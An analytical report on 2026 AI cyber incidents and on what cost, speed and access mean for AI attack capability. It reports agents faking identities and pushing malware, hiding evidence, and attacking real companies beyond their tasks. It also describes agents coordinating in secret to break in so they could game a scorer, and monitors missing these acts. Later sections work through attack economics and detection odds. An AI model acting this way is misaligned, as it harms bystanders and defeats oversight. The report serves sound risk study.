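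To test the combination properly, researchers would run the same model on the hacking alone, the persuasion alone and both together. Suppose it hacks successfully in 90% of runs and persuades in 40%. If the two are independent and combining them makes neither harder, 36% of the joint runs should succeed. A lower rate would mean that combining them makes the task harder, and a higher one would mean that one skill helps the other, for example because the model uses stolen emails to work out what to say.

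Such a test would be expensive. To detect a drop from 36% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, researchers would need about 140 joint runs, each with at least one real person. The institute gave each model only 10 or 12 runs on its ranges. Researchers would also have to deceive the participants, or tell them in advance and make them warier than most employees are. Simulated employees would be cheaper and raise no ethical difficulty, but a model that fooled them might not fool real ones.

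## Incidents in which AI agents combined skills

No test combines hacking with persuading real people, but in July 2026 an AI agent tried this without being asked. During a routine hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it began pressing a stranger to accept malicious code. In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into real companies during tests.

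These incidents are more realistic than any cyber range because the people and companies affected did not know that a test was going on and could defend themselves. They are also messier, because nobody planned them as experiments and investigators have had to work out from logs which skills an agent used and which one failed.

### The AI Security Institute's test

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an older one. It ran them with safeguards off and gave them the internet access a human attacker would have. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

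Most of the actions were part of one long effort by Mythos 5. Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it turned instead to an open-source project, to which anyone can propose code changes. The project's maintainers had nothing to do with the test. The agent researched them, created several false identities and submitted a change containing hidden malicious code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that it then posted endorsements from accounts it controlled and emailed the developers under invented names. When a member of the public identified the malware, the agent removed the evidence, called the code an accident and timed further endorsements to look independent.

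A human maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

In this run, a single model planned, wrote malicious code, tried to persuade people and worked without supervision. It is the clearest real case so far of an AI agent using these skills together, but it is a long way from peak ability in all four. The persuasion failed, and the plan was poor because the project had no connection to the test. Even a successful attack would probably not have brought the agent closer to the data.

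It is harder to tell which of the agent's skills fell short. If it had hidden the malware better, it might hardly have needed to persuade anyone, and if its supporters had been more convincing, the maintainer might have read the code less closely. The maintainer also had an advantage over listeners in persuasion trials, because he or she could inspect the code, while they could only weigh what the AI told them. The institute thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

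The institute's choices also contributed to the agent's behavior. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and the institute had not instructed it to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%. Even this range is too narrow, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

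### Why the agent went on

The agent had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had targeted them only because it thought they were fictional, learning that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at the institute. They added facts to the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, showing that the maintainer was a real and unrelated person, and let the model continue in a simulation.

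After the researchers added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. It often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred from a file for AI coding tools that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such tools. The researchers found no clearly invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as real, and they concluded that the model was probably engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, driven by the goal of finishing its task.

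This flaw makes Mythos 5 more dangerous to bystanders but worse at carrying out long plans against real opponents. Such plans require knowing who the opponents are and predicting how they will respond, and the model misjudged something as basic as whether its target was part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, with safeguards off, and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

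| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | outside the task, or harmful |
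| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

These rates reflect both inclination and ability. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both score zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged an attack wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles. A more skilled model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well attack. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model lacks the skill, since Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as most of the models above it in the table.

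Astra's rate is the hardest to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It may behave differently when it takes its surroundings to be real. Still, it broke the limits of its task, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

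Both studies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model. The newer Claude models did much better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether they improved through better training or through recognising that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later models did so far more often. The two explanations are hard to separate in a simulation, because either would lead a model to leave the maintainer alone.

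### Single agents on the open internet

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own and later found a fourth from January. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to hacking exercises that one outside partner built. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In every run, one copy of Claude worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

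The most serious case again involved Mythos 5. It published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed the package. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter the database of a real security company. Earlier, it had needed a phone number to register an account. It tried to buy one with payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, but failed, and then found a way to register without a number. The agent was bad at getting money, a skill that most escape scenarios require, but here it could work around that weakness.

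Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed, almost without checking, that the company was a permitted target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts, then stopped after working out that its surroundings were real. Its decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript.

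These agents combined hacking with long unsupervised work, and none tried to deceive a person. Mythos 5 took a technical route in one exercise and a mainly social one in another. This suggests that a single model can choose between the two, although Mythos 5 was much less successful with the social route.

Anthropic first described the three incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept stating that the internet it saw was simulated. It withdrew that account in September, after its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context, and found them much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

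The model's biased reasoning also led some monitors to miss the Mythos 5 attack, which matters for scenarios in which an AI has to escape notice. Anthropic ran the transcripts past new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they accepted its reasoning that nothing real was at stake, although the model had not tried to hide anything. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of conduct.

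### Hundreds of agents against Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) revealed on 21 July that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, the hacking test on which Astra later scored 42.4%. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and given them no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out of the test environment.

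OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but many had impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat, they discovered they could leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

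According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents successfully attacked Hugging Face, running their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in its live systems and copying four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, The Decoder reports.

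The agents' strategy was much weaker than their execution. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. They didn't submit them because they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the hundreds of agents that took part in the attack could have submitted their answers before it began.

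### One system or a group?

Two models took part. The main one was an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents running Sol, the second model, posted on the board, reproduced an attack method that others had found, and read small amounts of private data. The combined skills therefore belonged essentially to one model, running in hundreds of copies.

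A group of agents combined the skills. One agent found working credentials and later a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another was the first to run commands there, and hundreds more tried to extend the access. An agent that called itself a successor to the board's founder handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

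Some of those milestones required sacrifice, such as an agent volunteering for an experiment likely to ruin its own task so that the others could learn from the result. Other agents acted as recruiters and pressured those with little of their budget left. The incident therefore involved persuasion, but the targets were mostly copies of the persuader, with the same training and aim. No agent is known to have deceived a human during the incident.

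Agents can be much more likely to complete an attack if they share discoveries. Suppose a hypothetical attack needs four discoveries in a row, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making any one of them. A lone agent makes all four with a probability of 0.005⁴, less than one in a billion. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes all four is still under one in two million. If they share each discovery as soon as anyone makes it, the group has a 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or 97%, chance of completing each step and an 89% chance of completing all four.

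The real advantage was smaller, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so their attempts are not independent. The agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts, and METR found it difficult to determine how much of the collaboration helped them and how much distracted them. But the calculation still shows how a group can do what none of its members could do reliably.

The copies had the same strengths and gaps, so the group still did not combine the best skills of different agents. They pooled lucky successes, memory and working time. The incident is therefore strong evidence that running many copies can make up for a low success rate, but weak evidence that it can make up for a missing skill.

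People supplied much of what the group needed. OpenAI paid for the computing, chose to train the agents for persistence and collaboration, and connected them to the same service for installing software, which the agents turned into a message board. The group also depended on OpenAI to keep it running. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified in the attack, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. METR could not establish why the runs ended.

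### Attacks that people directed

In the incidents so far, nobody wanted the attack to happen. When a criminal or a spy is involved, they can supply whatever skill the AI lacks, which makes the AI's own contribution harder to measure.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. In its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases.

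That 80–90% is a share of the labour, which is weak evidence of whether the AI could have managed alone. If a campaign depended on five decisions, and the model would get each right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right without people in only 33% of campaigns. This would be true even if it already did nearly all the work between those decisions. The operators also chose the targets and built the framework Claude worked in.

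Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret it had stolen, so somebody had to check its results. The human operators did the successful persuading in the campaign. They told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic is almost the only source for this, and it published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its estimate.

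AI played a smaller part in the Binance theft, and people disagree about how much it mattered. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported in November that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, in which the thieves staged false job interviews and took control of an AI tool. According to The Jerusalem Post, the security executive Ori Segal considers Binance's hijacked tool the only new element. He thinks the thieves could have carried out every other step without AI.

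If Segal is right, people did the planning and persuading, and AI's role was as a weakness in the victim's defenses. The theft would then be evidence of how much damage a patient human team can do, and a reason for companies to guard the AI tools that have access to their systems, but not evidence that an AI attacker combined skills. Binance's finding that the thieves hijacked the tool fits this reading, since they may not have needed AI to do so.

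### Possibility and frequency

A single confirmed case proves that something can happen. The events of July 2026 showed that AI agents can break into real companies on their own initiative, and that they have tried to deceive strangers to do it. Estimating how often they would is much harder, because it requires knowing how many agents had the opportunity.

The institute's figure of 10 runs in 122 is the most useful one available, because all of those agents had internet access. Anthropic's figures don't show how often Claude attacks outsiders when it can. Its incidents occurred in seven runs, and its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, but most of those agents may have had no way of reaching anyone.

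Some incidents go unnoticed for a while. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, which came to light only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is more reassuring about incidents that resemble the known ones than about any that look different.

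OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents using the shared service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Hugging Face detected the later break-in, which a smaller victim might never have noticed, and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

The record leans towards noisy attacks, because attacks that fail at the first step leave little to report and successful ones go unnoticed when the agent covers its tracks. So the known incidents cannot establish that AI agents are bad at hiding, although Irregular's tests of Astra suggest they are. Even the Hugging Face evidence has gaps, because METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, apparently in small experiments meant to fool the scorer.

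Experts disagree about what the incidents show about the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the agents did what people had built and told them to do, and that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried because agents from several companies took routes that nobody had authorised. Meta, for instance, disclosed that one of its models had attacked another company after a testing error put the model online. Behaviour that appears in models from different developers is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. Mitchell's argument is more relevant to the agents' motives, since all of them were pursuing hacking tasks, and does little to weaken the evidence of their ability.

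All the test incidents happened with safeguards off. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, and OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both companies were assessing their own products after the fact, but an ordinary customer probably could not easily repeat what these agents did.

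Safeguards are sometimes off outside laboratories too. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the organisations that Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 for defensive work also get it without the filters built into Fable 5. The spies of 2025 used an ordinary product with its protections in place and got past them by lying to the model.

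## Cost, speed and access

OpenAI reduced the agents' refusals before the Hugging Face attack, paid for the computing and let the agents run for days. Most people who might misuse an AI have to pay to use it, and the company that sells it filters their requests. An escaped AI would have no filters, but it would have to find hardware to run on. The same model can therefore do much more in a laboratory test than it can for a particular user.

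### What a larger budget buys

Developers charge for AI by the token, and a model uses more tokens when it reasons longer, works longer or tries again. Top scores usually come from runs with generous limits on all three.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that when models could use up to 50 million tokens on each hacking task, their success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

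When a model's success rate rises with the logarithm of the tokens it uses, the first successes are cheap but reliability is expensive. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Each doubling of tokens adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the curve continued, a 90% success rate would take about 113 billion tokens per attempt, and each attempt would cost about $23,000, compared with $10 at 50 million tokens.

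AI agents need many tokens to complete long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. No model the institute tested could complete The Last Ones, its 32-step attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. Progress also looks faster at the higher limit. The Decoder gives a doubling time for task length of 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million.

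The strongest models may need less computing. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its set of single-skill hacking tests, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest of those tasks would take a person 12 hours. For complete attacks, however, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven earlier models, released up to February 2026, and found no point at which extra computing stopped helping.

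Outside hacking, a larger budget sometimes does almost nothing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 on five other benchmarks and compared the usual budget with a larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
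| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming tests were small partly because the budgets were already large and less than doubled. HealthBench is more informative, because a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and least where feedback is weak or absent.

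A larger budget would probably make an AI system much better at hacking but only slightly better at persuasion, because a hacker can see whether a break-in worked, while a persuader often can't tell whether someone has really changed their mind. In the persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing the best of many drafts, which is much like using a larger budget, barely helped the leading companies' models. Extra spending would therefore probably make a system's abilities more uneven, whereas these scenarios assume it is the best at everything.

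Models also gain more from repeated attempts when they get feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that could resubmit answers without learning whether they were right eventually found the correct answer 1.39 times as often as on their first submission, compared with 2.03 times when the software told them whether each answer was correct. An attacker gets this feedback automatically from the target's computers, whereas an AI trying to win over an official may only notice that the official has stopped replying.

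### When more reasoning costs less

A higher reasoning setting does not always cost more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each reasoning setting with two kinds of scaffolding. The standard scaffolding keeps only the model's own notes between moves, while the other also keeps its hidden reasoning.

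| Reasoning setting | Score, notes only | Cost, notes only (rounded) | Score, hidden reasoning preserved | Cost, hidden reasoning preserved (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
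| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

With notes only, Astra scored more than three times as high at the maximum reasoning setting as at the low one and cost a third less, probably because a model that has not worked out the rules wastes many moves. With its hidden reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so the scaffolding mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. An operator with the same model but poorer software could therefore pay more for much worse results.

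### AI prices and human wages

GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy, the simulated company network, cost a median of $168. Constantin reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that the median for the older GPT-6 Astra was $429. If a skilled penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their networks) charges $100 an hour, $168 buys about an hour and 40 minutes of their time. At that assumed rate, an expert would charge about $2,000 to complete The Last Ones, which is much easier than Zero Energy and takes an expert about 20 hours.

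These prices cover only successful runs. The security lab Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on Zero Energy, so its cost per success was close to the cost of one run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so its cost per success can't be calculated, and paying for more runs like those tested might not have produced a success.

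Cost per success is high when the token budget for each run is so small that almost every run ends early. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer succeed because of an earlier mistake. An attacker who wants the most successes for their money will choose a budget near the lowest-cost point, which may be well below the budget that gives the highest score.

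AI is cheaper than people at hacking, but not at every task. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, before small bonuses. Astra's best result cost $18,817, enough to pay people for about 1,470 attempts, which is many more than the number of games in the test.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, gives an idea of what a buyer loses by choosing a cheaper model. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Ergo is therefore nearly eight times cheaper per success. In a hypothetical job with ten independent steps of similar difficulty, Ergo would succeed 1.3% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 20%. But if Ergo could recognise each failure and make one independent second attempt, it would complete the job 27% of the time for at most a fifth of the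 price of Opus 5.5. A second attempt would not help on steps that Ergo can never do, or where the first mistake raises an alarm.

### How fast prices fall

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI examined six benchmarks over about three years to early 2025 and found that the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the performance level. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest drops were recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

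The cost of hacking has also fallen. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes the company's test of whether publicly available models could find a critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that was not in their training data. The best model of some months earlier had spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and by September one could find it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells security testing, the test covered a single flaw, and finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack. Still, the cost on Zero Energy also fell, from $429 to $168, between two models released about ten weeks apart.

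The newest abilities remain expensive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, but prices ranged from one cent to $150. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes. Its successors may also use more tokens per job, because longer tasks need more.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that abilities which depend on long reasoning carry a lasting cost, because users pay for the reasoning every time. Epoch AI published a reply that accepts much of his analysis but argues that this cost may not last, because the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. When a model first masters a difficult attack, only well-funded users may be able to run it often. If the price falls tenfold within a year, the $168 attack will then cost about $17, but defenders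 will also have had that year to prepare.

### Thinking time in a conversation

Long reasoning improves many scores but delays the answer. Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-priced Google model, produces about 127 tokens a second, according to Botmonster Tech's *Gemini 4 Neon almost beats Opus 5.5 at coding* (2026). At that speed, a 294-word message, the average length in the contest between AI and expert debaters, would take about three seconds to write. If the model first reasoned for 16,000 tokens, the limit on each call in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the listener would wait more than two minutes.

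The delay from hidden reasoning may not matter in a text chat. The human debaters took about 95 seconds over each message, and an AI that matched their pace would have time for about 12,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. On the phone, a one-second pause leaves time for only 127 tokens. An AI posing as a colleague could therefore plan its emails carefully but would have to answer quickly on a call. It could prepare for the call, and a slower copy could advise it while it talked.

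The persuasion trials do not show how much skill a model loses when it has to reply at the speed of spoken conversation, because the AI wrote its messages without that time limit. A model may also need different settings to score high on long-reasoning tests and on persuasion, so it might not do both in one conversation.

### Racing the defenders

In a break-in, time matters because defenders may find the intruder. Suppose they detect intruders at a constant rate, once every 24 hours on average. The chance of working unnoticed for t hours is then

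e^(−t/24)

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy would stay unnoticed about 80% of the time, and its median run of 15.4 hours about 53% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would stay unnoticed 17% of the time. All three runs count as successes if nobody is monitoring the network.

OpenAI offers a fast mode for GPT-6 Astra that is up to twice as fast at twice the price. If it halved the attack's entire 42.6 hours, the chance of staying unnoticed would rise from 17% to 41%, and the attack would cost $858. The gain would be smaller in practice because an attacker also spends time waiting for scans and other programs. Working faster might also create more suspicious traffic per hour, and an attacker could lower the detection rate by acting less often.

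Running more copies does not shorten a chain in which each step depends on the one before. Copies can search different parts of a network at once, but no copy can use a password until one of them has found it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that splitting a budget among parallel attempts helped most on questions that a model answers without tools, and least on tasks where the model changes its environment as it works.

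In OpenAI's simulations of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Newer models can be both faster and better, so the conflict between speed and quality may ease. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds on a reverse-engineering task that might take an expert 12 hours. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that, in contests run by the hacking-training company Hack The Box, teams with AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more of them.

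None of these results shows how much a model's performance drops when it has only ten seconds to answer, or one hour before a security team arrives. The institute's budget studies limit tokens rather than time. In the study of the five other benchmarks, the researchers re-ran every attempt in which a single model call hit the 90-minute time limit, so slowness alone never lowered a score.

### One task at two budgets

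This example shows how cost, speed and number of copies interact. It uses AISI's illustrative success rates, 30% for a full run of 50 million tokens and 5% for a short run of 2 million, and its average price of $10 for a full run. The other assumptions are invented: a short run costs a twenty-fifth as much as a full one, a full run takes five hours and a short one 12 minutes, and the operator's hardware can run 500 copies at a time.

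| Number of runs | Tokens per run | Total cost | Expected successes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | $10 | 0.3 | 5 hours |
| 1 | 2 million | $0.40 | 0.05 | 12 minutes |
| 25 | 2 million | $10 | 1.25 | 12 minutes |
| 10,000 | 50 million | $100,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 10,000 | 2 million | $4,000 | 500 | 4 hours |
| 250,000 | 2 million | $100,000 | 12,500 | 100 hours |

If each run attacks a different company and any victim will do, short runs are the better choice. They cost $8 per success, compared with $33 for full runs, so $100,000 produces about four times as many break-ins. A criminal gang would therefore have little reason to pay for peak performance.

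The choice between short and full runs is harder when the operator needs to get into one particular network. If runs are independent, 25 short runs have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for one full run at the same price. But the 5% success rate of a short run may mean that one network in twenty has an easy flaw and short runs can't get into the rest. In that case, all 25 runs have only a 5% chance of producing a success, and the operator has to pay for full runs. Some of AISI's tasks fit this pattern, since no attempt solved them until the budget passed 10 million tokens.

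### The limits on many copies

Scenarios often assume that a system that can do something once can do it thousands of times in parallel. In AI 2027, Agent-5 runs as 400,000 copies. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 10,000 attacks of the same length as those on Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million. A government could easily afford this, and so could the thieves who took $6.3 billion from Binance, but an AI that had just escaped with no money could not, at least at first.

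Hardware is a separate limit. An attacker with enough hardware to run 500 copies of a model at a time would need almost 13 days to carry out 10,000 attacks of 15.4 hours each. The first victims might raise the alarm within that time, and the companies targeted last would then have fixed the flaw before they were attacked. A customer can avoid this limit by renting capacity from the developer, but thousands of accounts doing similar work are easier to notice than one. A thief who runs a stolen model avoids the developer's monitoring but has to supply all the hardware.

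An operator with a fixed amount of hardware can run a few copies of a model with a lot of time to reason, or many copies with a little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI Sable faces this choice after its escape, when it has much less hardware than before. A scenario in which every copy performs as well as the best single run needs enough hardware to run them all at that level.

### Who can use what

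The effect of a safeguard depends on who is using the model. Four groups face quite different limits:

| User | Strongest version available | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The public | released models with filters; open-weight models | price, refusals, monitoring |
| Vetted users | some released models with fewer filters | approval, a known identity, price |
| Developers' own staff | unreleased models, sometimes with fewer refusals | internal monitoring and security rules, shared hardware |
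| Thieves of model weights | whichever model they copied | the theft itself, hardware, technical skill |

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A scenario about "the best Claude model" therefore has to specify which customer is using it. Anthropic restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, more tightly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes Project Glasswing, which gave that model to participating technology vendors to find and fix software flaws.

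OpenAI gives users different levels of access to the same model. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra reviewed code for security problems and fixed them, but it refused more advanced work, such as writing a program to demonstrate an attack. The company planned to relax some of these limits through a programme called Daybreak, so that defenders could test flaws and analyse malware. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

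These refusals are imperfect. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker making ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may lead OpenAI to treat the account as high risk. A long attack would also have to get past the filters many times, so the safeguards probably make such an attack slower and easier to detect.

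The filters also make the public version of a leading model like Fable more uneven, since they weaken its hacking much more than its planning or writing. An ordinary customer might fill the gap by using the leading model for planning and an older, unfiltered model for hacking, but would have to hide the purpose from the leading model's developer.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's employees can use models that nobody outside the company can buy. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal said the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

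Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her account relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problem is solvable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

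Public test results therefore probably understate what the strongest existing systems can do. The advances Mills lists cover several fields, which gives some support to the assumption that one system leads in everything. But persuasion isn't among them, and her sources gave no scores showing whether a single model leads in all the fields she lists.

Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers but doesn't prevent the model itself from causing harm, as when an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff who want to misuse a model also face fewer obstacles than the public. They may not pay for computing, and some need to test models with reduced refusals for their jobs.

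Developers can limit the internal use of their own models. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, protected its weights more strongly, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. An AI acting against its developer from inside would face the same controls. If it escaped with its weights, it would no longer be monitored but, like someone who had stolen them, it would be short of hardware.

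### Stolen and open weights

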